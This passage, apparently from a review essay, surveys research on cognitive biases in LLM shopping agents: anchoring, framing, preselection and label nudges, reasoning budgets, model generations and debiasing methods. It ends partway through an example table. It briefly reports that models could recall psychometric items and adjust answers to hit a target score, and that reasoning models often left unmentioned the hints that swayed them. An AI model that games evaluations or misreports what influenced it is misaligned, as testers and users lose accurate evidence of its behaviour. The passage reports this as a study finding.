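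Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which a model's confidence predicted its resistance to anchors better than its accuracy did. A model could resist an anchor when it was confident but wrong, and remain susceptible when it was right but unsure. An unsure model has good reason to give weight to an honest former price, but no reason to give any to a number from a slot machine. If the pattern holds for shopping, agents should be easier to anchor when a product is obscure than when it is well known.

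### Have the models read the experiments?

Models have almost certainly read about the wheel-of-fortune anchoring experiment and the disease framing problem, so a human-like answer may be a recollection. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) supports this concern. Across 21 models and four well-known psychological questionnaires, models could recall items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Recognizing a bias test could make a model look more biased, if it repeats what people did, or less biased, if it gives the answer that textbooks call rational.

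*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, which rewording a famous test item can defeat, from knowledge spread over many texts, which calls for new test material. Several teams have written such material. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 tests of 30 biases and found evidence of all 30 across 20 models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, wrote 220 decision scenarios with psychologists and collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models. The responses matched the bias being tested in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

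Valencia-Clavijo kept the famous question about African countries only as a check and left it out of his totals. He also replaced the anchors 10 and 65 with other pairs the same distance apart, and estimates still mostly moved towards the anchor. The invented currencies serve a similar purpose, since Tenits cannot have appeared in any model's training data.

These designs make it unlikely that models are merely reciting particular vignettes. They do less to rule out that models are responding to a familiar type of experiment, because a new story about a coin toss still looks like a psychology test. A mock shop with one altered badge looks more like an ordinary product page than a textbook problem, and badges changed agents' choices there too.

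### What each explanation predicts about fixes

If pretraining largely determines which biases a model has, a company building a shopping agent should gain more from choosing a different base model than from changing its instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues suggest removing harmful examples from pretraining text and tracking biases during pretraining. This may be difficult. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* notes that developers can balance a dataset to reduce a social bias, but that cognitive biases pervade language and someone has to decide which are worth keeping. For example, an agent that learned to ignore every earlier number would also ignore honest former prices.

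Biases from later training should be easier to change, and the butterfly study partly supports this. Further training reduced the share of questions with shallow biases by 10.3 percentage points and the share with deep ones by 4.5. But shallow biases were more than twice as common to begin with. If the starting shares were the 25.0% and 10.8% measured after instruction tuning, both fell by about two fifths. Changing the prompt reduced the shares by 5.8 and 1.6 points, or 23% and 15% on the same assumption.

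The shared attention heads suggest that one internal change could weaken the effect of several kinds of cue. *CogBias* (2026) also found that biases correspond to separable patterns of activity inside models, which activation steering would need. For anchoring, the overlap between low and high anchors implies that a single fix might work for both, but developers would have to retest it after any further tuning.

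If the biases come from mimicry, warnings should do little, because models copied loss aversion even from papers that described it as a bias. Warnings about decoys failed in the hiring experiments, which is consistent with this account. Hiding reports of other people's choices should work better, as should changing how the agent compares options, for example through joint evaluation. For anchored prices, the confidence result suggests a simpler remedy, which is to have the agent look up what such headphones usually cost before it opens the seller's page.

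## What model size and reasoning change

A company that can't retrain a model can still switch to a larger one or let its current model think longer before acting. *Dual-process theory* gives a reason to expect longer thinking to help. It divides human thinking into System 1, fast and automatic, and System 2, slow and deliberate. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Working it through gives 5 cents. GPT-3 often answered 10 cents too.

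If biases are System 1 errors, and the reasoning a model writes before it answers serves as System 2, then more reasoning should reduce bias. Developers can test this because many models let them set a *reasoning budget*, a limit on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in that reasoning.

In 2013, Hansen and Jespersen refined the theory by separating nudges that act on automatic thinking from nudges that give people something to think about. A preselected option takes effect when the shopper does nothing, while a message about what other customers liked works only if the shopper reads and considers it. Unlike the original theory, this refinement predicts that more reasoning will weaken the effect of preselected options and strengthen the effect of messages about other customers.

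### Six groceries and two nudges

Halimeh and colleagues tested both predictions in a simulated online grocery shop modelled on a 2021 experiment with people. They told each agent to buy food for a meal with friends, using a browser to choose between two products in each of six categories, such as pasta and coffee beans. A third of the agents saw a neutral shop. Another third found one product in every pair already selected and could keep or change the selection. The rest saw one product in every pair labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

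Because of counterbalancing, agents that ignored the nudges would choose the nudged product 50% of the time, whichever groceries they preferred. The researchers used six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They turned reasoning off for half of each model's agents and set it to high for the other half. In total, 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices.

The researchers first had the models count letters in real and made-up words to check that the reasoning setting made a difference. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with high reasoning. On the hardest item, counting the w's in "waspbewwy", it rose from 53.0% to 96.8%.

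In the shop, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning. They chose the labelled product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with high reasoning. These changes look small partly because the percentages were already close to 100%. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping a preselected product (odds ratio 0.51) and increased the odds of choosing a labelled one (odds ratio 1.71). The refined prediction held for both nudges, while the simple one held only for preselection.

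The rise from 96% to 98% for the label may mean that reasoning improved the agents' choices. The label implies that customers were less satisfied with the other product in the pair, so an agent that otherwise has only a picture and a short description to go on should choose the labelled product nearly every time.

Keeping a preselected product is harder to defend, because the preselection contained no evidence of quality. But the user had stated no preferences, so it isn't clear that keeping it did any harm. In a stricter test, the user would ask for something specific, such as the cheapest pasta, and the page would preselect a different one.

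Both nudges also worked in the original experiment with people, though less strongly. People who enjoy effortful thinking were only slightly less likely to keep the preselected product, and that result was inconsistent. The experiment with agents better isolates the effect of deliberation, because it changed how much the same model reasoned instead of comparing people who differ in many ways.

### Flagships and small models

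The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The first three models in the table are the ones Halimeh and colleagues call flagships, and the last three are smaller models from the same companies. The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Model | Kept preselected product: no reasoning | Kept preselected product: high reasoning | Chose labelled product: no reasoning | Chose labelled product: high reasoning |
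|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | nearly 100% |

Reasoning removed the effect of preselection in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which chose the preselected option 48% of the time, no different from chance. It reduced the effect in GPT-5.4 and, to a lesser extent, in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It made no clear difference to the two Claude models or to GPT-5.4-mini. With reasoning, the label's effect clearly grew only in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hardly grow in the flagships, since they already chose the labelled product at least 98% of the time.

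Averaged over both reasoning settings, preselection multiplied the odds of choosing a product by 4.6 in the flagships and 15.9 in the small models. The label multiplied them by 108 in the flagships and 17.6 in the small models. (Claude Sonnet's perfect score makes the 108 imprecise.) Larger models were therefore influenced more by evidence about the product and less by the page's initial state. This is roughly what a user would want, but it also means that a seller who invents the evidence profits more when the agent runs on a larger model.

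The researchers did not plan this comparison, which uses three models of each size. The companies don't publish their models' sizes, and "flagship" is a loose term, since Anthropic also sold the more capable Opus models. Differences between companies are at least as striking as those between sizes. With reasoning on, the two Google models were 40 percentage points apart on preselection, while the two Anthropic models were 9 points apart and both stayed at 90% or above.

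### Models that do not reason at all

If reasoning weakens the effect of preselection, models that can't reason should be especially prone to it. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran the grocery experiment on three decision models, which choose among options without generating text. Each model completed 600 shopping trips.

| Decision model | Kept preselected product | Chose labelled product |
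|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 99.4% | 96% |

In the neutral shop, the models chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time. All three responded more to preselection than to the label, while text-generating agents on average did the opposite. Kaltenpoth and colleagues see this as a System 1 pattern, and TypeSafe AI markets Jev as a "System One" model.

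But the lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because text-generating agents with reasoning turned off still responded more to the label (96%) than to preselection (92%). Only two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed the same order as the decision models. The order may therefore depend as much on a model's size or training as on whether it reasons.

The way decision models act could also push their shares towards 100%. At each step, the software gave the model the page's text, its past actions and everything it could click, then carried out the option with the highest probability. It therefore chose the leading option every time, even when that option was only slightly more probable than the others. One option was to move on to the next category, and a model that did so straight away kept the preselected product. The task text and software also differed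 slightly from those in the earlier study, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

With a decision model, a completed trip took 5.8 seconds and cost about an eighth of a cent on average. That was 8 to 19 times faster and 60 to 280 times cheaper than with the text-generating agents, according to the researchers. A company that chose a decision model for a shopping agent would save most of the cost of each trip, but the agent would almost always accept whatever the shop had preselected.

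### The budget requested and the tokens used

The grocery experiment compared no reasoning with a lot of reasoning. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University also tested amounts in between. If reasoning corrects bias, each increase in reasoning should reduce the bias further.

He took 30 business scenarios from the test set by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Besides anchoring, framing and loss aversion, these were the availability heuristic (judging events as likelier when examples come easily to mind), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what it has already cost). Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with the biasing feature. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, and the score for a scenario is

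s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the biasing feature, and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the same direction as the human bias. If the biasing feature moves the average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-option scale, the score is 0.16. Each average came from ten runs, and the study took 12,350 calls to seven models from four families.

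Kraishan requested thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens through a service that passes requests on to different providers. The table shows the average number of tokens each model used.

| Limit requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
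| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 used almost the same number of tokens at all three positive limits, because the service converts a limit into an effort level. DeepSeek-R1 went over the 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls, and Qwen3 did so in 52%. Both also kept reasoning when the limit was zero, so Kraishan discarded those runs and compared the two models with non-reasoning versions from the same families. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the limits and used more tokens as they rose, and it never came close to the higher ones.

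The tokens used matter more than the budget requested. GPT-5.1 thought for the same length of time at every budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, so its flat bias across that range doesn't show that eight times as much thinking makes no difference.

Kraishan therefore compared bias with the tokens used, and no model's bias reliably fell as it thought more. But the ranges were narrow. Claude's scenario averages ran from 0 to about 800 tokens, GPT-5.1's from 0 to 225 (about one long paragraph), DeepSeek-R1's from about 700 to 2,800 and Qwen3's from about 500 to 3,400. We can't infer from these results what happens when an agent thinks for 10,000 tokens before it buys.

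The reasoning models were not reliably less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts either. They scored 0.031 higher on average when the direction of the shifts was ignored (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). Every model family averaged between 0.24 and 0.30 on this measure. The interval is compatible with a small increase in bias or no change, but it nearly rules out a useful reduction.

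### Only anchoring looks human

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. Its average score was 0.163, and it appeared in all seven models. More thinking didn't reduce it, but an instruction to restate the anchor may have reduced it slightly. Framing (−0.336), loss aversion (−0.586), confirmation bias (−0.139) and escalation of commitment (−0.070) went in the opposite direction in every model. With only five scenarios per bias, framing was the only one of these four results that was statistically reliable. The availability score was close to zero.

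A negative score can come from rational choices. Kraishan points out that someone who maximised expected value would also score below zero on the loss-aversion scenarios. Those scenarios account for roughly a third of the models' average bias, so a model that became more rational on them could look more biased overall. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting models' answers into rational, human-like and other, so an answer that isn't human-like can be either better or worse than a person's.

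The reversed framing score is more puzzling, since gain and loss wording moved models in the human direction in the Penn State card study. The different scenarios may explain this, because loss wording can make a model bolder or more cautious depending on what it describes. The test set may also have the wrong sign for some framing scenarios, which would reverse the score in every model. Kraishan notes that his results differ from those of Malberg and colleagues but could not determine why. A wrong sign would not affect his comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, which used only the size of the shifts.

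Anchoring may persist despite longer reasoning because a model that doesn't detect the anchor's influence has no particular reason to correct for it. Kraishan cites work in which reasoning models usually didn't mention the hints that had swayed them.

### A game with a price on information

Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh used a game with points, which makes it possible to tell whether following a nudge was a good idea. The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize, and the prizes differ in value. The contents are hidden, but the player can reveal cells one at a time and choose a basket at any point. The score is the value of the chosen basket minus a deduction, usually 2 points, for each cell revealed. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible strategy earns about 184.

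The researchers gave 14 models a text version of the game, with functions for revealing cells and selecting baskets, and compared the models with people who had played it in an earlier study.

The default option was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was not offered as the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. The stronger reasoning models (GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did not differ significantly from people.

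Another version of the game suggested a basket at random and revealed one of its valuable prizes for free. People accepted 35% of suggestions made at the start of the game and 25% of those made after a first choice. Eight of the 14 models accepted early suggestions significantly more often than people did. For late suggestions, many models accepted between 42% and 77%, but o3 Mini accepted only 7%. The stronger reasoning models again resembled people, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 13% of late suggestions.

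In a third version, revealing a cell in one row took 1 point instead of 3. When this row did not hold the most valuable prize, people still started there 57% of the time, and many models did so in more than 80% of games. This is a less convincing example of bias, because revealing cells in that row did use fewer points.

The researchers then varied the reasoning effort of three models. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at minimal effort, but less often than people at medium effort. It took 64% of early suggestions at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, both significantly more than people, but the difference was no longer significant at medium effort. With the cheap but less useful row, GPT-5 improved as it reasoned more, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse. Cherep and his co-authors conclude that reasoning can restore human-level sensitivity in some configurations, but inconsistently.

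Asking a model to think step by step, or showing it games that people had played, did not eliminate the excess sensitivity. Training a model to reason seems to matter more than prompting it to.

### What the extra reasoning buys

Even at low effort, GPT-5 used about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step. A game with a default took between 1 and 12 steps, so one game could use up to 6,000 reasoning tokens. Low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost about 100 times as much.

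Those multiples come from the games with a default, which was usually a good choice. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points when the game offered a default, and nearly all models scored between 175 and 179, including those that accepted it automatically. GPT-5's extra reasoning therefore made it more selective about defaults that it could have always accepted with almost no loss of points. Paying for extra reasoning makes more sense when the game makes random suggestions. These barely changed people's scores, but all models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 scored below people in those games.

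A nudge can also raise an agent's running costs without changing its choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run with a default as without one, perhaps because it reasoned about whether to accept the default. A shop with many nudges might likewise make a careful agent slower and more expensive.

Effort labels are not comparable between companies. Cherep and his co-authors gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a medium budget of 1,024 tokens, which was the low budget for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's medium budget was 8,192 tokens, but the model used about as many tokens at medium as at low and behaved almost identically. Kraishan found the same gap between the budget and the tokens used.

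### Where arithmetic settles the matter

The most favourable evidence for reasoning comes from choices about gambles. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and also collected choices from 360 people in the United States. In the configurations they tested, conversational models were sensitive to whether a gamble was about gains or losses, while reasoning models largely were not. Conversational models also chose differently depending on whether a prompt stated the odds or listed past outcomes with the same odds. On a shopping page, the equivalent might be a stated 10% return rate versus a list of reviews in which one buyer in ten returned the product.

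Ge and colleagues fitted versions of prospect theory to the choices. One version has separate β parameters for gains and losses, each measuring how closely choices follow differences in value. A model with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β always takes the better option. If β is larger for losses than for gains, the model reacts more strongly to losses. A model that always maximised expected value would have the same very high β for both.

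*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found something similar using gambles with equal chances of winning one amount and losing another. Someone with a loss-aversion factor of 2.25, the figure from the earlier human data, would need a possible gain of $22.50 to risk losing $10. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on had a factor of about 1, so they accepted when the possible gain exceeded the possible loss. Some models without thinking became more likely to accept as the possible loss grew, apparently because they misunderstood the gamble. This suggests that part of the benefit of reasoning is better comprehension rather than less bias.

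Knipper and colleagues also reported that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than other models but showed no comparable improvement on other biases.

Reasoning plausibly helps here because writing out both versions of the disease problem shows that saving 200 of 600 people is the same as 400 deaths, and that the gamble also saves 200 on average. In the card study, the models answered with a single letter and could not write out such a calculation, which may be why their gaps were so large when they had no cards to read.

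### Newer versions of the same model

ACES originally tested models that lack reasoning or had it turned off, so those results show how model generations differ without it. The table shows how often each model failed to pick the better listing from a set of eight that were otherwise identical. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | Better listing 1% cheaper | Better listing 5% cheaper | Better listing rated 0.1 higher |
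|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 36.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer versions mostly violated dominance less often, but Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the higher rating more than four times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, even though it had almost stopped overlooking lower prices.

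Position effects did not fade in the same way. In the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, being in the top row slightly reduced a product's odds of being bought, multiplying them by 0.93. In the final version, which Google released to replace the preview, it multiplied them by 1.80. Although the products were the same, a different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the best sellers, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

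A model's behavior can also change under the same name. When the ACES team repeated its tests after about seven weeks, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row more strongly.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues later extended ACES to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They still report position effects that differ from model to model, a penalty for sponsored products and a large advantage for products the platform endorses.

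Size doesn't have a consistent effect either. Hagendorff and colleagues saw intuitive errors fade in ChatGPT, but those errors had first appeared as models grew larger, according to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also compared differently on two tests of the same broad type of bias. GPT-4o accepted a far higher premium for gain wording in the price-equivalent audit, but GPT-4o mini was more sensitive in the card study.

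### Which effects shrink, persist or grow

The table combines these results with a few from earlier experiments.

| Effect | With more reasoning | In larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a preselected product (grocery shop) | Shrinks in three of six models | Weaker in flagships |
| Choosing the product with a satisfaction label | Grows in two small models, near its maximum in flagships | Stronger in flagships |
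| Accepting a random suggestion (basket game) | Shrinks towards the human level | Weaker in the strongest reasoning models |
| Gain-loss wording of gambles | Shrinks | No consistent pattern |
| Framing in business scenarios | Persists, opposite to the human direction | Present in all seven models |
| Anchoring in business scenarios | Persists | Present in all seven models |
| Overlooking a plainly better listing | No direct test | Mostly shrinks |
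| Favouring a position on the page | Shrinks in one study | Persists, but favours different places |
| Decoys | No direct test | Stronger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 |

Reasoning may help mainly when the model can work out a better answer from the information it has, which would explain much of the disagreement. For example, it can calculate the expected value of a gamble, or reveal more cells before accepting a suggested basket. It can't check its answer this way in a business scenario with an anchor, because the text doesn't show what the right estimate would be. Bargaining is similar, and a high opening offer hurt the reasoning model o1's results about as much as GPT-4o's. When the cue itself looks like a good reason, as a satisfaction label does, more reasoning makes the model more likely to use it.

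This explanation came after the results, and some of the results don't fit it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have compared the groceries but kept the preselected product 90% of the time, even at high reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the cheap row of prizes more strongly when it had more reasoning tokens.

In ABxLab, GPT-5 and o3 responded much less to labels than GPT-4o did when products differed in price and rating, but they still responded strongly when the products were otherwise equal. Reasoning may help an agent compare real differences without giving it a way to break a tie. The prompt also matters. The grocery shop's prompt asked only for the agent's "preferred product", which made the choice close to a tie and may explain why the effects there were so large.

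Reasoning should help an agent shopping for headphones see that "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" mean the same thing. Its effect on how the agent responds to a crossed-out price is harder to predict, because the agent usually can't check that price against anything on the page. Reasoning could weaken or strengthen the effect of a decoy, since an agent that notices how the decoy compares with the target may discard the decoy or think better of the target.

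### How old the tested models are

Among the main reasoning studies, the grocery experiment used the newest text-generating models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their smaller versions. Kraishan tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 alongside older DeepSeek and Qwen models. The basket game tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest models in the ACES comparison of successive versions were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

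By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released newer generations of models. CAVEAT provides the closest evidence on a more recent model: drip pricing still sometimes misled GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort. More reasoning effort helped, but every task in that benchmark has a single right answer. Nobody has yet repeated the grocery experiment or the basket game on the current flagships. Gemini 2.5 Flash's response to the top row changed, which is a good reason not to assume that the flagships would behave like their predecessors.

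## Whether debiasing methods made for people work on agents

Psychologists have spent about fifty years looking for ways to make people's choices depend less on anchors, frames and other irrelevant features. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (2015), by Jack Soll, Katherine Milkman and John Payne, divides these methods into those that change the person, such as warnings and training, and those that change the environment where the person decides. A human shopper has little control over the environment, because the shop designs the page. A company that runs a browsing agent can change the agent's instructions or the model itself, and can also use software to rewrite the page before the model reads it.

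### Warnings and appeals to fairness

Warnings are easy to give, but they don't work well on people. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that an arbitrary number still pulled people's estimates towards it even after they were warned about its influence. Wilson and Nancy Brekke had suggested why in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994). To correct a bias, people have to notice it, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their judgment to adjust by the right amount. A warning gives them a reason to correct but rarely includes the size of the bias, so they may correct too little or too much.

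Valkanova and Yordanov gave their model recruiters a warning that explained the attraction effect, worked through an example of a biased hiring decision and listed ways to avoid one. Averaged over the six occupations, the warning made no detectable difference to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, though a test with only six occupations could easily miss a modest benefit. GPT-4's results also varied by occupation. The warning reduced the decoy effect in some occupations, including house cleaner and social psychologist, and made it slightly stronger in others. In places it reversed the effect, so that the decoy led GPT-4 to avoid the target, which is no more consistent than preferring the target because of the decoy.

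The researchers also tried four descriptions of the recruiter's role, which differed in length, flattery and instructions about unbiased decisions. The choice of description did not significantly change the decoy effect.

Instructions to ignore position did little better in the ACES mock shop, where Besbes and colleagues found that they did not substantially reduce the advantage of the top of the page, whether the model saw a screenshot or a text list. When the prompt also told the models to prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" tag, although some position effect remained. The one-sentence user profiles in ABxLab had a similar effect on the weight given to labels. Telling an agent what the user wants seems to change its choices much more reliably than telling it what to disregard, but an instruction to prioritise price only helps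 if the user wants the cheapest product.

Whether a debiasing instruction helps also depends on the type of question. In *CogBias*, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B chose the first answer to opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give 37%. A debiasing instruction raised their score for position independence by 40.5 points, on a scale from 0 (always the first option) to 100. But it made almost no difference when the models compared two items, and it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on judgment scenarios, which included anchoring. Shopping is more like the last two tasks than like an opinion survey.

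Warnings did help the buyers in the price negotiations, but they gave each buyer useful information about what that particular seller was doing, not just general advice about bias.

### Arguing against the anchor

People avoid bias better when they are given something specific to think about. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to consider how they would have judged the evidence if it had pointed the other way reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer applied the idea to anchoring in 2000. They asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price, and the price had less influence on experts who first gave reasons why it might be wrong.

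The closest test on models used a less demanding method than this. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan added an instruction to the five anchoring scenarios, telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, compared with an anchoring score of 0.163. On an 11-option scale, the anchor had been moving the answer by about 1.6 options, and the instruction reduced that shift by about 0.15 of an option. The reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057), and anchoring increased in one model, DeepSeek-V3.

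Restating a number draws attention to it without giving any reason to doubt it, so this result doesn't tell us whether considering the opposite would work. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found that step-by-step reasoning, instructions to ignore the anchor and requests to reflect on the answer were all insufficient. They concluded that a model needs hints from many angles so that no single one dominates. For a shopping agent facing a crossed-out price of $130, this would mean looking up what other shops charge for the headphones. If the model argues against the $130 without any new evidence, its arguments may be no better founded than the price.

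### Answering several questions together

Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that people can reverse their preferences when they see options together, a setup psychologists call *joint evaluation*. People who saw only a dictionary with 10,000 entries, in perfect condition, offered $24 for it on average, while people who saw only one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover offered $20. People who saw both offered $19 for the small one and $27 for the large one. It is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

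Yechiam and Tarabeih tried a version of it on GPT-4o. They started from their loss-aversion experiment, in which the model accepted or rejected six coin-toss bets after reading how people had behaved. Each bet paid $6 on one side of the coin and lost $2 to $7 on the other. When the model answered the bets one at a time, it copied people most strongly on the bet with a $5 loss, where rejecting the bet meant giving up an expected profit.

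In the new version, the model gave its answers to all six bets together. It then copied the people described in the reports only when the gain and the loss were both $6, so that accepting and rejecting had the same expected value. This result is promising, but it comes from a single model and a task where the right answers were unusually easy to calculate.

Hsee's subjects compared two products, whereas GPT-4o answered several versions of one question. A browsing agent usually sees products side by side, which is when decoys work. Evaluating each product separately would hide the decoy but also lose the benefits of comparison, as Jev's lower accuracy with separate yes-or-no questions showed. A closer equivalent of the GPT-4o test would be to ask the agent, in one prompt, whether it would pay $5, $10, $15 or $20 more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep". Seeing the four amounts together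 might make the higher ones harder to justify, but nobody has tested this on product pages.

### Letting the model clean its own prompt

In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024), Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues proposed a debiasing method with no close human equivalent, in which a model rewrites its own prompt to remove anything that might bias its decision, then answers the rewritten prompt. This "self-help" method reduced several biases without anyone having to write examples for each one. Its weakness is that the model must recognise the biasing part of a prompt to remove it, and the models tested are now long out of date.

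Most later tests asked the model to correct itself while the cue was still in the prompt, which is a harder task. Reflection, restating the anchor and warnings about decoys all gave weak or mixed results. These results do not show that rewriting fails, because a model given a clean prompt has no cue to resist. They give a company reason to separate rewriting from purchasing, so that the model that makes the purchase never receives the original wording.

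### Stating both halves of a probability

People also reason better when information is presented in a suitable form. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people medical and other statistical problems stated either as percentages or as counts of cases. Without training, people solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with counts.

Zhang and colleagues changed the form of the information in their questions about risky decisions, using a method they call *probability canonicalization*. For the user who is thinking of investing in a friend's startup, it works as follows:

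1. Find the stated probability and the outcome it refers to. Here it is a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to a positive outcome.
2. Subtract it from 100% to get the probability of the opposite outcome, which is 60%.
3. Replace the original statement with a sentence that gives both figures, always in the same order: a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome.
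4. Give the model the new version and ask for its advice.

The researchers tested this on 32 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared it with an instruction for the model to work out both probabilities itself and ignore the wording.

| Prompt | Advice differed between gain and loss wording | Extra risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational question | 34.2% | 0.36 |
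| Instruction to look past the wording | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The 6.7% is no more than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. This is not very surprising, because after step 3 the gain and loss versions contain the same sentence about the odds, so the model has no difference in wording to respond to. The method is almost certain to work if the conversion is correct.

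The conversion is the difficult part on a shopping page. The researchers already knew the probability in each question, while an agent's software would have to find it in a seller's text. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is easy to convert, but "hardly anyone sends these back" contains no number. A fixed form can also introduce its own bias. Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad, and they always put the good outcome first, which might make the advice consistently too optimistic.

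### A page turned into a table

The same approach could extend to a whole page. J. Edward Russo's *The Value of Unit Price Information* (1977) provides a human precedent. Shoppers spent 1% less when supermarkets showed unit prices on shelf tags, and saved 3% when the supermarkets also posted those prices together in an organised list. The list mostly made it easier to use information that was already on the shelves.

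Suppose a shop's page describes three invented pairs of headphones like this:

- **Aria.** Sponsored. Best seller! Was $130, now $90. Rated 4.6 out of 5. 9 out of 10 buyers keep it. 30 hours of battery life. Only 3 left.
- **Aria Plus.** $97. Rated 4.5 out of 5. 1 in 8 buyers returns it. 28 hours of battery life.
- **Boreal.** $84 plus $9 delivery. Rated 8.6 out of 10. 1 in 12 buyers returns it. 34 hours of battery life. Recommended by sound engineers.

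Aria Plus is a decoy for Aria. It is worse than Aria in every listed respect, but it has a better rating than Boreal. Software could add the delivery charge, convert the ratings to one scale, state both halves of each return rate, delete the badges and the old price, and remove any product that another one beats on everything. The model would then receive this table:

| Product | Total price | Rating out of 5 | Kept / returned | Battery life |
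|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boreal | $93 | 4.3 | 92% / 8% | 34 hours |
| Aria | $90 | 4.6 | 90% / 10% | 30 hours |

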